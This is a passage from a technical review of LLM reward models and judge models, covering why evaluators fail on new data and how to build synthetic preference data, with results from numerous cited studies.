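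The corrected evaluators were also used to label training pairs for two chat models. In all four combinations of evaluator and chat model, the length penalty gave the best length-adjusted win rate but lowered the unadjusted one. Which result matters more depends on whether users want long answers. The right penalty also depends on the scale of the evaluator's scores. In one published example, FsfairX scored a long answer with an invented "autumn hormone" only 0.0156 above a short, correct one, so a penalty of 0.001 per character would reverse the ranking if the long answer had at least 16 more characters. A team should set the penalty using its own labelled pairs and check accuracy separately for pairs where the better response is longer and pairs where it is shorter.

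### Conflicting criteria

Suppose two datasets contain the same question with the same two answers, one detailed and one brief. In dataset A, 80% of annotators prefer the detailed answer. In dataset B, 80% prefer the brief one. If a team mixes the datasets in equal parts, half of the labels favour each answer, and the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. If A supplies three quarters of the data, the share of labels favouring the detailed answer is

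$$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.65$$

and the best score difference is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. The evaluator then always picks the detailed answer, which matches 80% of the labels in A and 20% of those in B. Reversing the ranking would reverse the two figures. Any fixed ranking of these answers averages 50% over the two datasets, and collecting more pairs only estimates the 0.65 more precisely.

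The conflict disappears if the input includes the criterion. The team can add a line such as "prefer complete answers" to every example from A, and a different line to every example from B. The evaluator can then learn a score difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, with the first line and −1.39 with the second, which lets it match 80% of the labels in both datasets. This uses only the existing pairs. If the team cares about only one criterion, it can leave out the dataset that conflicts with it.

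The team can check whether criteria conflict by having its own annotators relabel about 200 source pairs. In the example, two annotators from the same group agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and two from different groups agree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. Careless labelling would bring both figures closer to 50%, but it would not push agreement between the groups below 50%. In real datasets, only some pairs depend on the disputed criterion, so the difference will be smaller, and the team should look for it among pairs where the responses differ clearly in length or style.

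An existing evaluator may not follow a criterion in its prompt. The best evaluator on RMGAP got about 73% of pairs right on chat and safety prompts, but only 66% on reasoning prompts. Training on examples that include the criterion should work better, because the evaluator can learn how the criterion should affect the ranking.

For judge models, a written list of criteria can be enough. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gave such rubrics to small Qwen 3 models and tested them on RewardBench. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 84.2% to 95.3% with a rubric that described a proper refusal and penalised refusing harmless requests. The researchers wrote separate rubrics for each part of the benchmark, so some of the gain probably came from matching the benchmark's labelling rules, but a team that writes its own criteria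 also wants its judge to match them. The safety rubric lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from 47.8% to 44.0%. On ordinary chat questions, a rubric also lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 2 points.

### Knowledge lost in fine-tuning

Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning damages knowledge the model already had. One possible cause is that a new reward model's scoring layer starts with random values, so the first training updates passing through it can distort the language model's internal states. Earlier theoretical work had shown that such distortion can reduce accuracy on new data.

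Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to prevent the damage by making the model keep its ability to write. They left the original output layer, which predicts the next word, attached next to the new scoring layer. Both layers read the same internal states, known as hidden states. Training then minimises

$$L = (1 - \alpha)L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha L_{\text{text}}$$

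where *L*<sub>reward</sub> is the ordinary loss on preference pairs and α sets the balance. In the version that worked most reliably, *L*<sub>text</sub> is low when the model gives a high probability to the preferred response. The hidden states therefore have to remain useful for producing text as well as for scoring it, whereas ANCHOR penalises changes to those states directly.

Yang and colleagues trained Gemma 2B evaluators on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets. They tested the evaluators on new pairs from that collection and on two other sets, HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and human judgments of chatbot answers from MT-Bench.

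| Training method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model frozen, only a new scoring head trained | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Three ordinary reward models combined | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| Hidden-state regularisation | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning gained 4.9 points over the frozen model on the source, but only 1.7 and 0.9 points on the other sets. This pattern can indicate lost knowledge, but a shortcut could also produce it, so the team should retrain on the same pairs with the text loss added. If target accuracy rises, lost knowledge is the more likely explanation.

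With 400,000 pairs, regularisation still raised HHH-Alignment from 73.4% to 79.8% and MT-Bench from 71.2% to 73.4%, although combining three reward models did slightly better on MT-Bench. Regularisation also reduced over-optimisation. In a best-of-N experiment with a larger evaluator and up to 405 responses per prompt, the quality of the selected responses, as measured by a stronger reward model, rose by about 1.5 points with regularisation, compared with 0.5 with ordinary fine-tuning.

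The method did less well in a later comparison. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) used the same kind of text loss on evaluators trained in English and tested in three other languages. Average accuracy over nine tests was about 61% with the text loss and 62% without it. When they had only ten labelled examples, the text loss lowered average accuracy from 84% to 75%. It helped when they trained on fragments of student arguments and tested on whole essays, raising the rank correlation with human scores from 0.51 to 0.56. The method takes few enough resources to be worth trying, but it may not help.

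### Values from the base model

A reward model that keeps what its base model learned also keeps that model's biases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. They used exhaustive token search, in which the reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This gives a complete ranking that doesn't depend on which answers were sampled. In an earlier search, two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preferences, but the Gemma-based one gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

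To measure the difference, Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To save computing time, they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists compiled. One dictionary covers agency, meaning individual goals and achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends"). When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effect size was 0.40 to 0.43, a medium effect by convention, which means that the averages differed by about 0.4 times the typical spread.

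Llama-based models lean toward agency only relative to Gemma-based models, since both have more communion words than agency words among their top-scoring tokens. Of the ten top-scoring tokens across the vocabulary, Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The second dictionary covers five moral themes, and its results are harder to interpret. For questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. For questions about the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed, while those for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction. A difference in values should reverse between the two kinds of question, so some of these differences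 may reflect the words themselves rather than what the models treat as good.

The split between agency and communion exists before preference training. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma models give to the same words, in both the pretrained and chat versions. They also compared 21 pairs of chat models, each with one Llama and one Gemma, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In every pair, "Freedom" was more characteristic of Llama and "Love" of Gemma, and the gap generally grew with model size.

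The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, more data reduced the gap, and roughly 100,000 pairs were needed to largely close it. A reward model built on Qwen, which leaned further towards communion than Gemma, still differed from the other two with that much data.

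Published reward models that use Yang and colleagues' regularisation still showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Nobody has trained matching models on the same data without the regularisation, so this doesn't prove that the regularisation preserved the gap. But the method is designed to preserve the base model's abilities, and it could easily preserve the model's leanings too. Using it to remedy lost knowledge may therefore make the problem of inherited leanings worse.

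Christian and colleagues studied mostly single-word answers and didn't measure how often these leanings change the verdict on a full response. Before blaming the base model for a transfer gap, a team should train evaluators from two base models on the same pairs, then have people label pairs from the target task on which the evaluators disagree. If people usually side with one evaluator, the simplest remedy is to use its base model. Otherwise, the team can add human preference pairs, ideally ones in which the values in question conflict.

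### Explicit and implicit reward models

The same base model and the same preference pairs can produce evaluators that transfer differently. Researchers call DPO scorers implicit reward models, and they call ordinary reward models, which have a scoring layer, explicit. An implicit model's score is

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the trained model's probability of giving response *y* to prompt *x*, π<sub>ref</sub> is the same probability under the original model, and β is a constant.

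*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared implicit and explicit reward models using three base models and several datasets of chat, instructions and summaries. The two were about equally good on familiar data, where the explicit model was ahead in 52% of comparisons. On data from other sources, the explicit model was ahead in over 90%. Across five kinds of distribution shift, the implicit model was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

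*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* explains why an implicit reward model can misjudge a good response whose wording differs from its training examples. Suppose a model is trained to prefer "Yes, I agree" to "No, I don't". An explicit reward model computes its score from a hidden state that reflects the meaning of the whole response, so the score of "Absolutely" tends to rise too. An implicit model learns to give a higher probability to the particular words in "Yes, I agree". Because probabilities have to add up to 1, other wordings can become less likely even if they mean the same thing.

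In a small experiment with statements to agree or disagree with, the explicit and implicit models were both 100% accurate on the wordings used in training. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, but the implicit models fell to about 2%. This is far below chance, so training had pushed the scores of the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

The paper also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The researchers used a puzzle in which a correct answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time but never produced a correct route, so learning to recognise them evidently did not require learning to write them.

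With real datasets and six base models, the average accuracies were as follows:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New mathematics examples | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
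| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row qualifies the 2024 result. Implicit models did 10 points better than explicit ones when the target was a different subject, and the paper doesn't establish why. A team with an implicit model should therefore have someone reword a sample of target responses without changing their meaning. Adding a scoring layer and retraining on the same pairs is likely to help if the verdicts change, but could make the evaluator worse if they don't.

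### Judges that reason first

For judge models, the choice is whether to have them write out their reasoning before the verdict. Jayarao and colleagues ran the same Qwen 3 models with reasoning switched on and off, so differences in training data don't confound the comparison, and they showed every pair in both orders. With the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised average accuracy on RewardBench by about 10.5 points. Most of that gain came from difficult chat comparisons (60.1% to 78.8%) and reasoning tasks (77.1% to 96.1%). On ordinary chat, accuracy rose by only 1 point.

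Reasoning used 1.8 times as much computation. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt used about 8 times as much and gained only 4.5 points. Providing a reference answer from a stronger model used less, about 1.4 times as much, and raised the score on difficult chat comparisons to 70.3%.

Reasoning also made the judge's verdicts more stable. When the order of the responses changed, the judge gave the same verdict in 91% of cases with reasoning and 83% without it. When another model padded the worse response with extra words, the figures were 83% and 74%. With reasoning, the judge also changed fewer verdicts when told that 90% of people preferred one of the responses. Shortcuts of this kind, such as favoring longer responses, make evaluators fail on new data, so reasoning may also help them transfer.

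The evidence for that is indirect, because Qwen's training data is not public and may have included RewardBench. A translated version of the benchmark gave a similar gain, from 75.6% to 84.5%. Model size limits how much reasoning helps, since the smallest model stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety questions even with reasoning on. On safety questions, the rubric worked better than reasoning for every model except the smallest.

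### Using unlabelled text from the target

A team often has plenty of target responses but no labels for them. Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL, uses these responses to make the evaluator's hidden states similar for source and target. It adds a second small network, the critic, which takes the hidden states as input. Training alternates between updating the critic to give source and target examples different values and updating the language model to make that harder. During the second step, the scoring layer also learns from the labelled source pairs. If training succeeds, the critic can no longer distinguish the two domains, and a ranking learned on the source should also apply to the target.

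The paper gives a bound on the target error:

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \frac{K}{2}\,W$$

where ε<sub>S</sub> is the source error, *W* is the distance between the source and target distributions, and *K* limits how quickly the evaluator's score can change from one input to a similar one. The bound assumes that a single standard of quality applies to both domains. If source and target annotators want different things, making their data look alike will not help and may hide the difference.

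In the main test, Wu and Choudhury trained evaluators on English answers from Reddit and tested them on Korean, Thai and Chinese versions. DIAL raised average accuracy from 0.621 to 0.661, about the same as training on labelled pairs in the target language. The gain was largest where ordinary transfer had been weakest. But all the foreign text was machine-translated, so its topics and opinions were the same as in the English data. DIAL might do less well on real Korean forum posts, which would differ in more than language.

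Results in other settings depended on how similar the tasks were. Accuracy rose from 0.845 to 0.920 with ten labelled safety examples and 130,000 unlabelled ones from the same dataset. It rose from 0.671 to 0.703 in transfer from clean to error-filled English text. Rank correlation with human scores rose only from 0.508 to 0.556 in transfer from argument fragments to whole essays, while training on labelled essays gave 0.855.

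Alignment can also match the wrong things. Wu and Choudhury describe a source task in which the odd one out is a vegetable among fruits, and a target task in which it is a fruit among vegetables. An evaluator could align the source's fruits with the target's fruits, learn to pick whatever isn't a fruit, and get every target item wrong. Checking the result therefore still requires a small labelled target set.

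### From symptom to remedy

Editing one feature, hiding the prompt and rewording the responses are tests that need no training, so it makes sense to start with them. Relabelling source pairs takes a few days of annotators' time, and comparing training methods or base models takes extra training runs. An evaluator can fail for several reasons at once, so the team should apply one remedy at a time and measure each on the same labelled target pairs.

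| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy without synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Changing only length or layout changes the verdict, and people disagree with the new verdict | Shortcut | Apply a length penalty or similar correction, tuned on target labels |
| Hiding the prompt barely lowers accuracy on pairs that depend on it | Shortcut that ignores the question | Train on existing answers matched with the wrong question |
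| Target annotators agree with each other but not with the source labels | Conflicting criteria | State the criterion in the input, or leave out the conflicting data |
| Fine-tuning helps on the source but hardly at all on the target | Lost pretrained knowledge, or a shortcut | Try hidden-state regularisation on the same pairs |
| Evaluators with the same training data but different base models disagree, and people side with one | Values from the base model | Change the base model or add more human preference pairs |
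| Rewording a response without changing its meaning changes the verdict | Implicit reward model | Train an explicit reward model on the same pairs |
| A judge that answers immediately fails mainly on difficult comparisons | No reasoning before the verdict | Switch reasoning on, or use a larger judge if it is very small |
| Accuracy falls in a new language or style although the criterion is the same | Unfamiliar text | Use domain-invariant training with unlabelled target text |

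## Making synthetic training data with a strong model

Few of the remedies in that table help an evaluator whose training data lacks the tasks, responses or errors it meets in use. A strong model can supply examples of these. A team first chooses tasks and writes prompts for them, then produces responses of differing quality and labels which are better. For a judge model, it also adds written reasons for the labels. Finally, it filters out bad examples and mixes the rest with human data.

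### Choosing tasks and writing prompts

Many teams start from prompts that people have already written. UltraFeedback, for example, drew on existing instruction datasets. Such prompts show what users want and how they phrase it, but each collection over-represents whatever its users asked, and some of its prompts may also appear in benchmarks.

A model can write prompts for the missing subjects, but without further guidance it tends to return to a few topics. Banerjee and colleagues varied their prompts by giving the generator a randomly chosen persona each time. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) planned the subjects in advance, taking 724 in 12 disciplines from China's catalogue of undergraduate programmes. For each subject, GPT-4 proposed types of question over three rounds, made their descriptions clearer and more realistic, and then wrote prompts. It checked each prompt for missing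 material, such as an article it was supposed to include for summarising. A second check caught tasks that a language model can't do, such as actions in the real world, and GPT-4 had up to three attempts to fix them. This produced 27,715 prompts in Chinese.

DeepSeek-V2 followed the same steps and wrote 50,929 prompts, spread across the 12 disciplines in almost the same proportions. The catalogue therefore controlled the mix of subjects, whichever model wrote the prompts. But a list of degree subjects leaves out shopping advice and small talk, and it doesn't control which mistakes appear in the responses. A team training an evaluator could list the subjects in its target task and the kinds of error it wants in the responses. With 40 subjects, 5 kinds of error and 10 prompts for each combination, the team would need 2,000 prompts and could see at once which combinations had none.

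In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained the same judge on pairs from four sources and tested it on RewardBench. Their results suggest that the choice of tasks matters. Safety pairs raised safety accuracy the most, from 69.2% to 87.0%, and mathematics pairs raised reasoning accuracy the most, from 78.5% to 83.0%. Only general reasoning pairs helped with difficult chat comparisons. But coding pairs raised safety accuracy almost as much as safety pairs did, to 85.3%, so some of the gain probably came from practice at judging in general.

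### Producing a better and a worse response

The simplest way to get two responses is to sample one model twice. The differences are realistic but often small, and every response has the same style. Using many models gives more variety. Jin and colleagues collected responses to each prompt from 65 models, ranging from 0.5 to 236 billion parameters. Since 65 responses form 2,080 pairs, the researchers grouped the responses by similarity into five clusters and kept one from each, always including GPT-4's. That left 10 pairs per prompt to label.

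A team can also ask a model for a response of a particular quality, as Prometheus's developers did. But responses written to be bad may not resemble the mistakes models make when they try to answer well. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues compared two ways of making the worse response in a judge's training data. The judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench when the model was asked directly for a bad answer, and about 84% when it was asked for a good answer to a slightly different question.

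### One question and three sources of labels

Suppose the prompt asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:15. One response adds the 10 minutes to 15:00 and the 2 hours 15 minutes after that, and answers 2 hours 25 minutes. Another subtracts 1450 from 1715, gets 265, reads this as 2 hours 65 minutes, and answers 3 hours 5 minutes.

The team can have the teacher read both responses and pick one. This works for any task, including those with no single right answer. The label will be wrong if the teacher makes the same mistake or prefers the second response for its tidy layout. An error is unlikely on a question this easy, but the questions worth adding are often hard for strong models too.

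Labelling by construction doesn't require anyone to compare the responses. The model answers the original question, then writes a related question and answers that too. The first answer is labelled as the better response to the original question, and the second as the worse. Suppose the original question asks how long a train journey takes, and the correct answer is 2 hours 25 minutes. If the related question asks when the train arrives after leaving at 14:50, the answer "17:15" is fluent and relevant but wrong for the original. If the related question asks for the journey time in minutes, the answer "145 minutes" is also right for the original, and the label trains the evaluator to reject a correct response. The label can also be wrong if the model got the original question wrong.

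When the correct answer is known, a program can label each response by comparing its final answer with 2 hours 25 minutes. A program that doesn't convert units will reject "145 minutes". Any program that checks only the final answer will accept a response that counts 20 minutes to 15:00 and 2 hours 5 minutes after that, because the two mistakes cancel. This method can't rank two correct responses, and most tasks have no answer key. To test the other methods where a key exists, the team can label responses to a few hundred questions by verdict or by construction, and count how often the key contradicts the label.

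### Labels from the teacher's verdict

*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) took its labels from GPT-4, as UltraFeedback and Prometheus did. It collected answers from 11 open models to 105,000 questions, paired the answers at random, and had GPT-4 score each pair and explain its scores. When GPT-4 judged the same pairs again with a reference answer, its scores and judgments changed for most of them. A teacher model's judgments therefore depend heavily on the information it is given about the question, and providing a reliable reference answer is worth the trouble where one exists.

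Jin and colleagues had their judge models compare responses in pairs, because in early trials the models often gave similar responses identical grades. Each judge compared both responses on relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, then did so again with the order reversed. On a sample of 300 pairs, three doctoral students agreed with one another 77% to 80% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 79% to 89% of the time. The six judge models agreed with one another 90% to 96% of the time. The higher agreement among models could mean that people are less consistent, or that the models share biases and mistakes. If they share mistakes, a vote among six models is much weaker evidence than six independent opinions. The students were computer scientists, so their agreement with GPT-4 is weak evidence of its accuracy on subjects such as pharmacology.

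Training evaluators on a strong model's judgments remains common. In *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on its translation models, Cohere describes training an error detector. Human labels alone barely improved on the baseline, perhaps because the annotators were inconsistent, so Cohere had a strong judge mark the errors in real machine translations. Models tend to mark trivial faults, so *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) has them rate each error's severity and discards the mildest errors. COMET performed competitively when trained on the remaining labels.

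### Labels by construction: Self-Taught Evaluators

To train a judge without human preference labels, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues selected 20,582 reasoning prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Mixtral, an open model, wrote two responses for each prompt. The worse one was its answer to a related prompt.

Training then went in rounds. For each pair, a model wrote up to 15 judgments with reasons. The researchers randomly kept one of the judgments that agreed with the constructed label, and dropped the pair if none did. They trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on what remained, and the resulting judge wrote the judgments for the next round. Each round's training started again from the original Llama model.

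| | RewardBench overall | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Agreement with people on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.4% | 58.9% | 69.2% | 78.5% | 77.8% |
| After round 1 | 83.9% | 69.0% | 85.7% | 82.6% | 79.0% |
| After round 3 | 87.5% | 79.1% | 89.7% | 83.9% | 78.9% |
| After round 5 | 88.3% | 84.2% | 91.5% | 81.0% | 78.9% |

The same procedure with human labels from HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the HelpSteer series, reached 87.0%. Training on the synthetic pairs raised accuracy by 12.9 points on RewardBench but only 1.1 points on MT-Bench, where people supplied the labels. On HelpSteer2's human-labelled test, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. One likely reason for the larger gain on RewardBench is that many of its difficult chat pairs come from LLMBar, in which the wrong response often answers a similar but different instruction. The synthetic pairs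 were built the same way, so the judge had been trained on the kind of error that part of the benchmark tests.

The mathematics pairs in the comparison of four sources came from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and were labeled using its answer key. After one round, the judge trained on these pairs scored 79.3% overall on RewardBench.

### Planting errors that an evaluator is known to miss

Developers who know which failures their evaluator overlooks can make training examples of them. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) did this for Google's translation metric. Real competition entries rarely contain an empty translation or one that stops halfway, so earlier versions were trained on few such failures. The developers wrote simple rules to damage existing translations and assigned each result a penalty from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). They used no teacher model for either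 step. To test the metric, they paired each synthetic example with its original and counted how often the metric ranked the pair correctly.

| Failure | How the rule makes an example | Penalty | Accuracy without synthetic data | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | Deletes the text | 25 | 53.6% | 97.3% |
| Gibberish | Strings together random words | 25 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Fluent but unrelated | Uses the translation of another text | 25 | 92.1% | 98.7% |
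| Incomplete | Removes a sentence, or 20–80% of the words from the end | 5–25 | 82.3% | 96.3% |
| Repeated | Writes the translation twice | 25 | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| No final punctuation | Removes it from the reference translation | 1 | 85.6% | 82.4% |
| Identical to the reference | Copies the reference translation | 0 | 72.9% | 75.1% |

The metric already caught repeated translations, so the developers left those examples out of the final training data. The punctuation examples didn't help. Juraska and colleagues suspect that the labels were partly wrong, because a penalty of 1 is correct only if the reference translation was perfect before the rule removed its full stop.

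Very little synthetic data was enough. For each type of failure, the developers used one synthetic example per 100 human-rated ones in the first stage of training and one per 5,000 in the second. Accuracy on ordinary translations changed by less than a point on each of four test sets. But the test used the same rules as the training data, so the gains show that the metric covers more of these failures, not that it would detect others. The comparison also used only one training run per version.

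Google kept the synthetic examples in the next version, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025). *HydraQE* (2026) uses the same kinds of damage for a metric that scores speech translation.

Simple rules can't easily produce a plausible mistranslation or a subtle logical mistake, so other developers have a language model plant the error. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025) tells GPT-4o to insert one error of a given type into a correct German translation, such as a changed number or a reversed negation, and change nothing else. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) trains a detector on errors planted in operator manuals for farm machinery. *FormalRx* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4 to plant errors in mathematical statements translated into a formal language that a computer can check. Guided by a list of error types, the model turned 17,000 correct translations into 70,000 faulty ones.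 About 56,000 of these still compiled, and 52,521 passed a second model's check that the error was real and correctly labelled, so about a quarter of the planted errors were unusable.

Planted errors have reliable labels but may not resemble the errors that models make on their own. In RewardBench 2, models' own errors were harder to spot. *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (2025) compromises by passing texts through one translation system after another, so that they gradually get worse. The resulting errors come from real systems, but they tend to affect words and grammar more than, say, cultural fit. The labels also depend on a second metric, xCOMET, so its blind spots carry over into the training data. Cohere's developers went further and used only errors that translation systems had really made, but they had to rely on a judge to find them. A team could use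 planted errors for failures that are rare in practice and have the teacher label real responses for the rest.

### When a pair reveals which model wrote each response

Labelling pairs takes even less work if a large model and a small one from the same family answer each prompt and the large model's answer counts as better. These labels are usually right, but the evaluator can match them by recognising the large model's habits.

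Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how strong this shortcut is. Suppose the stronger model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share *p<sub>s</sub>* of its responses, and the weaker model uses it in a share *p<sub>w</sub>*. Someone who looks only at that feature, and guesses when both responses or neither have it, can identify the preferred response with accuracy

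$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_s - p_w|$$

Suppose the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the weaker model in 30%. An evaluator that picks the response with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither has them, will choose the stronger model's response 75% of the time without using the content. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't weaken this shortcut. Overall averages can also hide it. If the stronger model uses bullet points 30 points more often in mathematics and 30 points less often in code, the two differences cancel in an evenly mixed dataset. But an evaluator that can tell mathematics from code still gets 65% right in each by picking the response with bullet points in mathematics and the one without them in code.

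In practice, length alone often indicated which model wrote a response. When the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was paired with the 0.6-billion-parameter one, the larger model wrote the longer response in 82% of response pairs. Length was nearly uninformative for OLMo 2 models, so the researchers looked at layout in answers to GSM8K problems. They recorded 11 features, such as bold text and numbered lists, and fitted a simple classifier to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. The classifier scored a random preferred response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of OLMo 2 models, compared with 50% for guessing. It did so 100% of the time for another pair of models, which the researchers had picked as an extreme case.

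They then used DPO to train several chat models on such pairs. For comparison, they used a dataset with the same prompts but responses from many models, labelled by a judge. They also tried a method without a judge, in which they sorted nine generators into three tiers by benchmark scores and preferred the response from the higher tier. The table shows the average change over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

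| Model trained | Many generators, judge's labels | One pair of generators (average of five pairs) | Nine generators, labels from tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

More generators helped three of the four models, though all four did better with the judge's labels. Another run pooled the seven generators from the single pairs and produced mostly smaller gains, between 0.11 and 1.21 points. In that run, each generator's responses were always preferred or always rejected, so a model could still infer the label by recognising which generator wrote the response. With nine generators, the middle tier's responses were sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected. The nine also included different models, so the mixed labels may not be what caused the improvement.

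Curci and colleagues trained models that write responses, so applying their results to evaluators is an inference. It is a fairly direct one, because a model trained with DPO is also an implicit reward model. With data from one pair of generators, accuracy on the training pairs was about 27% higher than with the judge-labelled data, yet the resulting models were worse. An ordinary evaluator could lower its loss with the same shortcut and then fail on responses from models outside its training data, but the study didn't test this.

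A team can easily check for the problem by fitting a small classifier on length and layout and measuring how well it predicts the labels within each subject. If it predicts them well, the team can balance the data so that each generator's responses are preferred about as often as they are rejected. Using many generators doesn't ensure this balance by itself. For example, every prompt in Jin and colleagues' data has a response from GPT-4, and if that response usually wins, its style will predict the label. Planted errors largely avoid the problem because the two responses are the same except for the error.

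### Adding reasons and filtering

Training a reward model requires only labels, but training a judge model also requires written reasons for it to imitate. JudgeLM learned to give its scores before its reasons, so users can save time by stopping it early, but the reasons then can't improve the scores. Self-Taught Evaluators give their reasons first. Zhu and colleagues, who built JudgeLM, also found that a judge trained without reference answers did poorly when given one, and that a judge trained with them did poorly without one. They fixed this by training on both formats.

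A common filter keeps only reasoning whose verdict matches the label, but this filter is weak if the model has many attempts. Suppose a constructed label is wrong, as with "145 minutes", and the judge's verdict matches it only 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of 15 verdicts matches is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. More than half of such pairs would enter the training data, each with an argument for the wrong conclusion. Requiring most of the 15 verdicts to match would remove nearly all of these pairs, but it would also remove difficult pairs with correct labels, which are the most useful for training the judge.

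Another kind of filter checks why one response is better. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, start from a written criterion, such as citing primary sources. A model writes prompts where the criterion might matter, and several models respond. One judge prompt scores how well each response meets the criterion, and a second, which doesn't mention the criterion, scores its overall quality. Both use a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers drop a prompt if responses that meet the criterion aren't clearly better overall, or are better by a suspiciously wide margin. For each remaining pair, they compare the gap on the criterion, Δ<sub>A</sub>, with the gap in overall quality, Δ<sub>B</sub>:

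$$\frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

If one response scores 9 on the criterion and 8 overall, and the other scores 3 and 5, the gaps are 6 and 3 and the ratio is 1. If the criterion scores are 8 and 6 and the overall scores are 9 and 4, the gaps are 2 and 5 and the ratio is 0.4. Most of the overall difference then has some other cause, such as clearer writing, and the pair falls below the cut-off of 0.6.

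Chat models trained on 20,000 of these pairs did better on most general benchmarks than ones trained on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. The criteria came from HelpSteer3, however, so the method still depended on human judgments. Each result came from a single training run, and none of the runs trained an evaluator. The filter also removes every pair in which the response that meets the criterion scores lower overall. This is a drawback when training an evaluator on an unusual criterion, because those pairs would teach it to depart from the teacher's general preferences.

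Filters that use a model need a human check. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) adds biasing features to responses and has a model remove cases where the edit changed which response was better. It then has people confirm, on a sample, that the original ranking still holds. The same check would work for any method that edits responses, and a sample of 200 pairs is enough to distinguish a 5% label error rate from a 20% one.

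### Mixing with human data

Human data can in principle correct a teacher's mistakes, but there is little evidence that mixing it with synthetic data helps. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues mixed their synthetic pairs with HelpSteer2 in five proportions. After one round of training, the judge scored 85.6% on RewardBench with human data alone and 83.5% with synthetic data alone. The mixtures scored between 83.3% and 85.8%, with no clear trend. The best results came from two human examples per synthetic one and from five synthetic examples per human one, so the differences look like chance.

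Banerjee and colleagues tested mixtures of human and synthetic data for chat models and also found no benefit. They spent $13,000 on each mixture, 95% to 99% of it on human data, and on average no mixture beat the better of the two sources alone. On summaries, for example, the Llama model won 52% to 56% of comparisons when trained on mixed data, 59% when trained on human data alone, and 72% when trained on synthetic data alone.

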